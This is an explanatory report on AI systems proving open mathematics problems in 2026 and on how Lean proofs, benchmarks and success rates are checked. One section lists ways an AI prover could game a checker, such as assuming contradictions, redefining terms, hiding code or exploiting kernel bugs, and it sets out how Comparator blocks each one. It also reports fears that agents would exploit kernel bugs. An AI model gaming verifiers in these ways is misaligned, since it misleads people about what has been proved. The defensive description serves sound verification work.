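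If each attempt costs $c$ dollars and independently succeeds with probability $p$, and a checker reliably rejects the failures, then a proof takes $1/p$ attempts on average and costs $c/p$. At $300 an attempt and a 1% chance of success, the average is $30,000, which is not much for a result that stays proved. A low success rate therefore makes theorems more expensive but no less sound. By contrast, a compiler that silently mistranslated one program in a hundred would be useless, because its users wouldn't know which one.

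The calculation doesn't help with a problem beyond the system's reach, because $p$ is then zero and no budget is enough. Repeated attempts by one model may also fail in the same way, so the hundredth may add very little. And nobody knows $p$ for a new problem, so the argument is a better defense of the theorems than of the systems.

That is why the number and difficulty of the results matter so much to this side. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, called the October release one of the biggest days in mathematical history in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A longer copy of the post, from Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, lists about a dozen results, any of which could have been "result of the year" in some area. A few of them show the range:

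- OpenAI's model found a way to multiply two $n \times n$ tables of numbers in about $n^{9/4}$ steps. The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$, and the previous record was close to $n^{2.373}$.
- It proved that a computer with very little memory gains no essential power from being able to flip coins, a statement that theorists write as L = BPL.
- It proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known this for whole numbers since the 1970s.
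- It nearly settled how much a quantum computer can save when it has to look up pieces of its input one at a time, a favorite question of Aaronson's since 1998.

Then, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, within hours of each other. Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent of an $n \times n$ table of numbers is far harder to compute than the determinant, although the two look almost alike. The determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a fixed power of $n$. Under Valiant's conjecture, this is impossible for the permanent.

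Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about $e^{(\log n)^{4/3}}$ steps, and OpenAI's gives $e^{(\log n)^{5/4}}$, leaving out constants in the exponents. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power $n^k$, which equals $e^{k \log n}$, so either one shows that the permanent needs more than polynomially many steps. The different exponents suggest that neither proof was copied from the other. OpenAI may have already had its proof and released it early because Anthropic moved first. Even so, two companies' systems had settled a question from the 1970s, which is hard to attribute to one lucky run.

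Some specialists, including some who had been unimpressed before, also consider particular results difficult. Bloom used to criticize people who measured AI progress by the problems on his website, because many of the solved ones were obscure and needed only routine changes to known techniques. He and Adamczewski nevertheless call the solutions of the unit distance conjecture and two other famous Erdős problems a "watershed moment". For Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the turning point was OpenAI's August release. Yuen hadn't heard of the Jacobian conjecture until it was solved, but had spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of the August problems. This is good evidence that the solved problems were not all easy ones that had been overlooked.

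*A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) relies more on the speed of improvement. Three years earlier, by Litt's account, AI systems couldn't reliably add two numbers. A year earlier, they had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By September 2026 they were resolving major open questions on their own. Selective reporting could explain a steady supply of successes, but it doesn't explain as easily why the solved problems kept getting harder. Rising budgets could account for some of that, since OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. They explain the rest less convincingly, because the October results each took a few hours of ordinary computing.

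### Whether critics keep moving the test

Aaronson also accuses the doubters of bad faith, or at least of forgetting what they said before. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), which appeared a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he describes a "neverending shell game". Each time AI does something dramatic, the critic replies that nobody ever doubted it could and names a further feat that would really count, then does the same when AI achieves that one.

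Aaronson proposes judging the news of September 2026 by the standard skeptics would have set in 2006, which nobody can now revise. His most skeptical colleagues would have said then that the time to panic was when AI solved major open problems, perhaps even one of the Millennium Prize problems. By that standard, he argues, the time has come, and honest skeptics should admit it.

Predictions of what AI can't do can go out of date quickly. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, Schneier (2026) argued in August that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The examples included an attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis. The essay limited its claim to the short term, but Alpöge and Claude had proved the hypothesis three months later.

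The charge is much less fair to people who ask for disclosure. In 2025, when AI companies reported gold-medal scores at the Olympiad, Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* recorded two objections. One was that contest questions are nothing like research, where a problem can take nine years instead of nine hours. The results of 2026 have resolved that objection. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, raised the other: the organization couldn't validate how much computing the systems had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. A year later, Tao asked for nearly the same information, which the companies still hadn't provided.

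Aaronson's time-travel test also answers a different question, whether something historic has happened. Someone can agree that it has and still not know whether to expect a machine to solve a graduate student's thesis problem within days.

Writing down the test before anyone knows the outcome keeps both sides from changing what counts afterward. If critics and companies accept a list of problems in advance, critics can't later call the problems easy and companies can't leave out the failures.

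### When a proof counts as finished

Aaronson concedes part of the case for putting understanding first. In an update to *The Mathocalypse*, he says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians would find uses for some of the ideas "*if and when*" they understood them.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academic research to found a machine-learning company, made the case for understanding in April, before AI had settled any of the famous problems. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes his second-best theorem, which appeared in a preprint on Garside theory, a specialized area of algebra. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem ought to exist and finding definitions that would make it easy to express. The statement was easy to write down, and the proof took a few easy pages.

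One of those definitions later became the key to Bessis's solution of a classical conjecture. The solution made his reputation, but he thinks the definition was the better piece of mathematics. He half-jokingly describes the profession's unwritten rules: definitions bring no credit, explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He calls this the theorem economy. If he is right, a machine that proves conjectures on request could wreck this system of rewards while leaving the most valuable part of the work almost untouched.

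Tao reaches a similar conclusion by revising the goal of solving as many problems as possible. That goal alone invites wrong proofs, so somebody has to verify them. Verified proofs can be unreadable, so somebody has to explain them. Other mathematicians then have to absorb the result and use it in their own work, and the best version has to reach the textbooks. AI has sped up solving and verifying far more than the later stages, and Tao predicts "proof indigestion", with finished proofs piling up faster than people can absorb them. He suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof as incomplete until someone can explain it, even if software has verified it.

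AI-written proofs often treat routine and difficult steps in the same smooth style, so they may be easy to read but hard to learn from. A human author who struggles with a step usually shows it in the text, through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers learn where to slow down.

One of the October papers was hard to read. It proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can find an even slightly better approximate answer than today's standard method does. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had been working toward a proof for most of her career. She read OpenAI's paper on the night of its release and found it impossible to follow without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and its central construction was unlike anything she knew. The proof came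 with a Lean certificate. She had spent only one evening on the paper, and she also thought that people had a lot to learn from it. But her experience shows that a leading expert can at first learn almost nothing from a proof that passes every mechanical check.

Tao says that thoroughly digesting a theory matters outside mathematics because many applications have to wait until people have done it. He also notes that AI depends on the results. In the lecture, he said that mature theories and textbooks are what AI "uses for its success", according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). By October his tone was sharper. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) blamed the current state of the subject on an "excessive emphasis" on having AI solve open problems.

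Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, gives a more concrete reason in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog. He imagines an AI system that designs an enormous fusion power plant using principles no human had thought of, with mathematical guarantees of safety. These guarantees are theorems about a model of the world, so they can show only that the reactor is safe if the plasma and the materials behave as the model assumes. Somebody has to judge whether they do, and nobody has experience with similar plants. Sahai wants communities of people who understand the guarantees well enough to decide whether to build the plant, though he sees no need for people to redo work that machines do more reliably, including the proofs.

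Others in this camp disagree about how worried to be. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, a talk he gave at an OpenAI meeting, describes a scenario in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI is far better than people at mathematics. He presents it as something to avoid, not as a prediction. In *A beginning for mathematics*, he traces the danger to how academic institutions work and argues that human understanding can still deepen. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that universities give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit they have given new proofs. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and would rather they asked what they want to happen.

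Borretti gives the bluntest reply in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*. If people plan to choose the problems and leave the proofs to machines, Borretti answers that AI will come to have better taste than they do. If they plan to teach what the machines discover, Borretti answers that AI will be the better teacher and that few people will want lessons on frontier mathematics anyway. These forecasts are untested, but Tao also expects AI to get considerably better at explaining proofs if it keeps improving at research tasks, which fits the forecast about teaching.

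A more modest reply is that people can often use a theorem without understanding its proof, just as number theorists already use the Riemann hypothesis without having a proof. So whether a proof counts as finished depends on what a reader wants from it, and doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

Both replies weaken Sahai's argument less than they weaken the others, because it is about who should make a dangerous decision, which better AI wouldn't settle. But it applies much more to reactors than to the permanent of a matrix.

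### Four questions that evidence can answer

Some of this disagreement is about what mathematicians ought to value, which no experiment will settle. The rest is about four questions of fact.

Anyone who treats the theorems as a record is relying on the announced results being correct and new. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. If many of the statements proved wrong, or many of the solutions were found in old papers, the record would shrink. If there were very few such cases, the complaint about contamination would be much weaker.

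If the systems solved a large share of problems that outsiders had picked in advance, with failures counted, that would resolve Tao's complaint about reporting and much of Marcus's. A very low success rate would make the results on Aaronson's list look more like lucky successes from a large number of attempts. The existing rates are hard to compare because OpenAI's 4,000 problems and Bloom's 68 differ in difficulty, and the models worked under different conditions.

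Rechecking a Lean proof tests only the proof. To test whether others can get the same result with AI, somebody has to run the system again or try a different one on the same problem. The two proofs of Valiant's conjecture are encouraging, though both came from companies with enormous resources. Stronger evidence would be a university group doing the same with a model that anyone can buy.

One test of the results is whether others use and extend them. Bessis and Tao have reason to expect that proofs nobody understands will lead to little new work. Borretti's forecasts suggest that machines could build on them without waiting for people. Shorter proofs, new theorems that borrow the methods, and applications would all count as evidence, whether people or machines produce them. But most of the famous results are less than six months old, and mathematicians can take years to absorb a difficult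 paper, so a lack of follow-up work is still only weak evidence against them.

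## Are the announced results correct and new?

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. People still have to check whether this statement matches the original problem and whether somebody had already solved that problem. The most famous results of 2026 have held up well under these checks, but many of the others had not yet been checked this way by mid-November.

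Until recently, few new theorems came with a formal proof, because writing one could take years. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years by Hales's count. AI systems can now turn a written proof into Lean, a process called autoformalization. Anthropic's system wrote its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. This speed lets a company release a new theorem and its formal proof together, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes.

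### What the kernel guarantees

The guarantee depends on Lean's logic being free of contradictions. Lean uses type theory, while most mathematicians learn set theory as their foundation. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a close relative of Lean's logic, and translates that logic back into set theory with some added assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore produce one in slightly strengthened set theory, which would be a serious problem for mathematics well beyond Lean.

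A more realistic worry is that a submission might exploit the programs around the kernel, or that the kernel might have a bug. The guarantee also covers only the Lean code, so a paper released with that code can still contain wrong steps or claim more than the code proves.

### How Comparator blocks false submissions

An AI system that gets credit for every accepted proof may find ways to get one accepted without solving the problem. In a December 2025 discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Jason Rute warned that a submission could simply place contradictory assumptions before a theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so such a theorem is easy to prove and worthless. Rute also thought that every added axiom made a proof twice as hard to trust. He considered Comparator, a tool meant to deal with these tricks, a beta version at best.

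By August 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom were accepting solutions to their Erdős problems only if they passed Comparator. According to Lean's documentation, somebody writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with the placeholder `sorry` in place of its proof. The submitter supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a full proof. A settings file lists the theorems to compare and the axioms the proof may use.

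Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, which stops a program from altering the rest of the computer. It then compares the two statements, checks the axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Adamczewski and Bloom explain why six ways to cheat fail in their setup.

| Way to cheat | Why it might work | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the local copy of Lean or Mathlib | The proof would compile against doctored files | Only the submitted source code goes to the checking machine, which has its own clean copy |
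| Hide a program in the proof file | Lean can run code while compiling, and that code could change the verdict | The sandbox restricts what the code can write, and Comparator decides the verdict outside it |
| Prove a similar but easier theorem | A hurried reader might not notice | The statement must be identical to the one in the challenge file |
| Redefine a term in the statement | With a different meaning of "prime", the same words could state something trivial | Every definition behind the statement must also be identical |
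| Assume the result | Lean lets users declare new axioms or leave a `sorry` in place of a proof | Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Skip the kernel | A debugging option turns off the kernel's checks, and other code can insert unchecked theorems | Comparator sends everything through the kernel again from scratch |

The axiom check also catches proofs that use `native_decide`, a Lean command that settles a claim by running compiled code instead of having the kernel check each step. Such a proof depends on Lean's compiler, which people know how to fool. Comparator rejects it because the command adds an extra axiom.

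The challenge file is useful to human readers too. In another discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, a user recommended writing one even after finishing the proof, because it gives other people an easy-to-inspect version of the theorem. They can read a short file instead of searching for the statement in a large library. But Comparator can't detect a misformalization in the challenge file.

### Bugs in the kernel

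Comparator also relies on the kernel, which had a serious bug in July 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, written with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The "disproof" exploited a fault in how the kernel handled one kind of nested definition, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

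Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Anyone with a proof of `False` can prove any theorem. The developers posted a fix within an hour of that report.

The bug was one of several. Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people feared that agents would start exploiting bugs instead of proving theorems. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to, and thought some supposed examples were publicity stunts.

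This is why Lean's developers recommend using several independent checkers, such as nanoda. Their slides, Lean (2026), point out that a disagreement between two independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. By December, a public collection held 36 checkers. Even so, the people who wrote them could all have misunderstood the same point, or the logic itself could have a flaw.

Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is sound. He had just finished it when Alpöge released the largest Lean proof that anyone had reason to doubt.

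### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. When the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except $s = 1$. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part exactly 1/2. As Maier explains, this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

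Mathlib's version is easy to compare with this. It is the statement that if $\zeta(s) = 0$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. The exclusion of 1 is a technicality. A function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives the zeta function a conventional value at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined.

The Lean code Alpöge posted on 20 November 2026 filled 175,187 files. Its five main theorems covered the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Claude had written a prose version more than 250,000 pages long, which Alpöge called a "massive, unreadable travesty".

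Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the blog Xena, had by chance published a test for such announcements eight days earlier. It consisted of four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

Compiling code on this scale takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

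This time others were ready to check the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the first day's checks at MIT. By 16:43 UTC, Andrew Sutherland had compiled every file without an error. The main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and the Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the library. By about 18:17, he had run every file through Lean's kernel. At 19:05, the checker nanoda accepted the full proof after running for less than 28 minutes.

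By that evening, con-leche had also accepted the proof and confirmed that all five theorems matched the challenge file. Comparator was still running. Buzzard's question about a kernel bug was the hardest to settle, because nobody had read the 17 million lines and the Collatz episode was only four months old. Con-leche made a hidden exploit much less plausible, since the exploit would have had to get past a checker with a proof of its own reliability.

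Sutherland ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, and Claude had also helped write the proof, but the verdicts came from the compiler and the checkers. He published his logs and the exported proof so that others could repeat the work. Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check, also with Claude Code, and reached the same result on 21 November.

The Lean and Mathlib communities published their joint statement that day, expressing "full confidence" in the result and answering all four of Buzzard's questions in the proof's favor. The formal statement was the vetted one in Mathlib, and Comparator and con-leche had independently confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Lean's kernel and several other checkers had accepted the proof, including con-ron, a second checker with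 its own correctness proof. The checkers had worked on an export with no runnable code, so malicious instructions in the original files couldn't have affected them.

The Riemann hypothesis is proved. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein checked the proof the next day with Comparator, which ran for five hours, and all six kernels accepted it. He had to run Comparator without its sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

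A human-written attempt appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, and that readers using AI models found apparent problems in it within hours. Those readers had to look for mistakes in the argument itself, whereas Alpöge's argument could be checked without anyone understanding it.

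### When the formal statement is wrong

The Poincaré conjecture says that a closed three-dimensional space is essentially a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Grigori Perelman proved it in the early 2000s. In 2026 an AI system disproved it in Lean.

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a simple harness, also called h1, on problems from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of conjectures written in Lean. The harness keeps a model working on a Lean proof until a separate program accepts the result or the money runs out. It produced a short, valid disproof of the formal version of a conjecture that Perelman had proved. But the formal version was missing a hypothesis, so the system had disproved a different statement.

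A missing hypothesis can make a formal statement false. For example, if a formal statement of the Poincaré conjecture didn't require the space to be closed, ordinary infinite space would be a counterexample, because every loop in it can shrink to a point but it isn't a sphere.

The Poincaré case was easy to diagnose because everyone knew that the conjecture was true. When a system disproves an open conjecture, the conjecture may be false or its formal statement may be wrong. A surprisingly short disproof is a reason to suspect the formal statement, but someone who understands both the original and the formal version has to decide. Moalla and colleagues found several such mistakes in Formal Conjectures, most of which its maintainers have since fixed. Moalla and colleagues consider finding these errors as important as their new proofs. That seems fair, because other groups test their systems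 on the same collection, which supplied 50 of the 68 formal conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom used. Bloom himself reviewed the other 18, which software had translated into Lean.

A formal result can also be correct but settle less than people assume. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine formal statements about Erdős problems. By Adamczewski and Bloom's account, the statements came from seven problems, and the system unambiguously solved only four. Two others remain open, because it proved only some parts of one and a variant of the other. The answer to the seventh depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The system proved the claim under one reading and disproved it under another, and a third is still open. Reporting nine solved Erdős problems would therefore more than double the number of clear solutions, even though every proof was valid.

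Some formal statements are too long to check quickly. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups are structures that describe symmetry, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, the definitions behind the formal statement take up around 5,600 lines of an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

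Buzzard thinks the existence of the proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If a wrong definition had left one of these groups out, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because adding groups to the list makes the theorem easier to prove, so a person still needs to read those 5,600 lines.

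### OpenAI's October release

About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. On Xena, Buzzard counted code for 290 theorems, and in around 38 of these cases the code didn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One such paper is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard thought this corollary was already impressive, and noted that OpenAI had never claimed the code covered everything.

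Leech and colleagues reported in October that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. If that figure includes Buzzard's 38 cases, it's too high. For many of the papers, nobody had systematically worked through the four questions by 12 November. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures, but until someone checks a certificate, readers are relying mostly on the company's word.

One of the most important October results now has a separate confirmation. OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function and the Dirichlet L-functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's zeta function, which leaves little room for error. Alpöge's theorem, which came from another company's system, is stronger and implies this one.

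The manuscripts without Lean proofs are less secure. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science results, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." OpenAI withdrew three of these manuscripts within 24 hours because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports, and the other two depended on the same construction.

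Some of the revisions to 14 other manuscripts repaired proofs or corrected statements, while others only clarified assumptions or updated a citation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). So not all 14 manuscripts had broken proofs. An OpenAI spokesperson described this as the normal back-and-forth of research and said the company would withdraw any paper it couldn't repair.

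The number of withdrawals was still three on 12 November, when Xena noted that none of those papers had Lean code. That is about 0.4% of all 722 manuscripts, or about 0.8% of the roughly 400 without Lean code. Both figures are minimums, because they include only the errors that somebody found and OpenAI couldn't fix. A low count after five weeks is encouraging, but many of these papers are long, and few people are qualified to read them.

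The papers also depend on one another, so a mistake in one can undermine others. According to Leech and colleagues, the 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either result by 10 October. If one is wrong, the proof will at least need repair.

Leech and colleagues call repairs of this kind normal in frontier mathematics, and they are probably right. One famous example is Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993, which had a gap that took more than a year to fix. But there is no sound figure for how often human mathematicians' papers contain serious errors. The fair comparison would be with human preprints before peer review, which authors often correct without anyone keeping count, so nobody can say whether OpenAI's manuscripts are more or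 less reliable than the average mathematician's.

### Old solutions announced as new

A Lean check doesn't show whether a theorem is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The problems were listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website, where "open" meant that Bloom was personally unaware of a solution. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the ten problems.

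Weil deleted the post. The searches were still useful because they found some obscure papers and improved the website's records. But finding an old proof shows a different ability from inventing a new one, and the announcement had confused the two.

Because of this episode, people now search the literature before they count a problem as solved by AI. AI models help with the search because they are good at finding old papers that use different terminology. By early 2026, Tao was keeping a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems, which separates apparently new solutions from those where somebody later found an earlier proof. An entry can move from the first category to the second, because a failed search doesn't prove that a solution is new.

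Another approach is to choose the problems more carefully. First Proof, the controlled test that Tao described in his July lecture, used problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but had never published or posted online. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that its referees judged whether each answer was correct and new, and whether its citations were accurate. For Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark, Bloom mostly picked problems that had received a lot of attention in recent decades. Experts are much less likely to have overlooked a published solution to such a problem.

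People can dispute credit for earlier work even when the theorem is new. Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that some mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had handled its ten August results, a complaint about research conduct that a Lean certificate can't resolve.

It can also be hard to tell whether a new theorem contains a new idea. The October paper on the zeros of the zeta function presents its contribution as a way to combine two existing methods, but Leech and colleagues note that it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes and similar numbers. They quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis.

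## How often do the systems succeed when failures are counted?

A mathematician can't judge from one correct, new theorem how likely an AI system is to solve the next problem. In 2026, several groups published counts that include failures. Their success rates range from 0% to 90%, depending mostly on which problems they chose.

### Aletheia's 13 answers to 700 problems

A success rate can mislead even when the number of attempts is public. Google DeepMind's Aletheia is an agent built on an advanced version of the Gemini Deep Think model. It writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, then repeatedly checks and revises it, searching the web as it goes. Around the start of 2026, DeepMind ran it on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open and reported answers to 13.

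Thirteen out of 700 is 1.9%, but only five of the 13 solutions seemed to be new, which is 0.7%. Aletheia found the other eight in the literature, so the 1.9% is not the share of open problems it could prove.

Dividing by 700 is also questionable, because it counts any correct proof that DeepMind's software discarded as a failure. The software discarded most of the answers, and experts then graded about 200 of the rest. Of those, 137 were fundamentally wrong. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them answered a version of the question that missed its point. That leaves 13 answers that correctly addressed the intended question, or about 6.5% of those graded.

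### Little-studied conjectures

The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) catalogs sequences of whole numbers, such as the primes, and many of its entries include unproved conjectures. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 of these conjectures. Google DeepMind researchers had assembled the list for an earlier project. They started with 2,649 conjectures and had Gemini pick 500 that were interesting but not famous and looked suitable for automated proof. A Gemini-based agent then stated them in Lean. Technical problems ruled out eight.

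Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $50 and no internet access. It could use a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed its remaining budget. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of the 492 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 solved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. DeepMind's own system, AlphaProof Nexus, had solved 44 with a much more elaborate harness.

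Adamczewski also gave several models $200 per conjecture on a random subset of 100. Their scores ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44% for Claude Fable 5. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more sophisticated harness made a difference.

This is a real success rate because the list was fixed, failures count and software checked every proof. The checking was imperfect, and Claude Opus 4.8's total fell from 147 to 144 when Adamczewski reran its submissions through Comparator, the stricter tool. Some of the formal statements are probably wrong too, and wrong statements tend to be easier to settle.

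The larger doubt is how much the conjectures matter. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For 47%, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references, so probably few people had tried to prove them.

Adamczewski gives the average cost per solved conjecture as $6 for GPT-5.5, $9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and $10 for Claude Opus 4.8, with a maximum of $47. These averages almost certainly leave out failed attempts, so they need correcting before anyone uses them to plan a budget. If $10 per solution covered everything, Claude's 492 attempts would have cost only $1,470 in total, or about $3 each, but failed attempts typically continued until they reached the $50 limit.

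Claude failed on 345 conjectures. If every failure used the full $50, the cost in dollars per solution was

$$\frac{147 \times 10 + 345 \times 50}{147} \approx 127$$

The $127 figure for Claude is an upper limit, because some attempts may have stopped early. The same calculation gives about $148 for GPT-5.5 and $187 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude is probably cheaper than GPT-5.5 once failures are included, because it had fewer of them, although GPT-5.5 looked cheapest when only successes were counted. Claude's figure is more than twelve times the published one, but it is still a low price for settling an open conjecture.

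### Sixty-eight hard Erdős problems

FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski and Bloom released in September, is the opposite kind of test. Bloom sought the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open on his website and chose 68 conjectures. Each had to be one whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

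The list reflects Bloom's tastes. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so one new idea might settle several of them. Three other entries concern the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the list includes each possibility as a separate conjecture.

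Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to deliver a Lean proof or disproof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

One of Astra's solutions was a proof about the primes that divide sums of pairs from a set of $n$ different positive whole numbers. Astra proved that, however the numbers are chosen, the count of different primes dividing at least one of the sums must grow faster than any fixed multiple of $\log n$. The attempt took 16 hours and cost $247.

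Its other solution disproved a conjecture about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph is bipartite if its points can be colored with two colors so that joined points always have different colors. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colors even if every finite piece of it was almost bipartite, however strict the meaning of "almost". Astra showed that under a strict enough meaning, three colors are always enough. This took 15 hours and $218.

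Astra would have scored three if its budget had been calculated differently. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half Astra's. Failed attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost less than $300 at the real prices. This excluded a disproof of problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, because it had cost $405. The correction was fair but imperfect, since Astra had paced its work using a budget display that overstated how much money was left.

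Two successes are too few to estimate Astra's success rate precisely. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 10%. A model that solved none could still have a true success rate of about 4%, because a model with a 4.3% rate would fail on all 68 about one time in twenty ($0.957^{68} \approx 0.05$).

The benchmark run doesn't clearly show that any model is better than the others. If all five were equally good and the two successes fell at random among their 340 attempts, a single model would get both about a fifth of the time. But Astra's lead is probably real, because it solved both conjectures again every time Epoch reran it on them.

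At $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3%, a solution costs about $10,000. This includes the failures, so the comparable OEIS figure is $127 rather than $10. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which brought Astra's total to five conjectures for more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. Some of that money went on solving the same conjectures again, so each new solution actually cost less.

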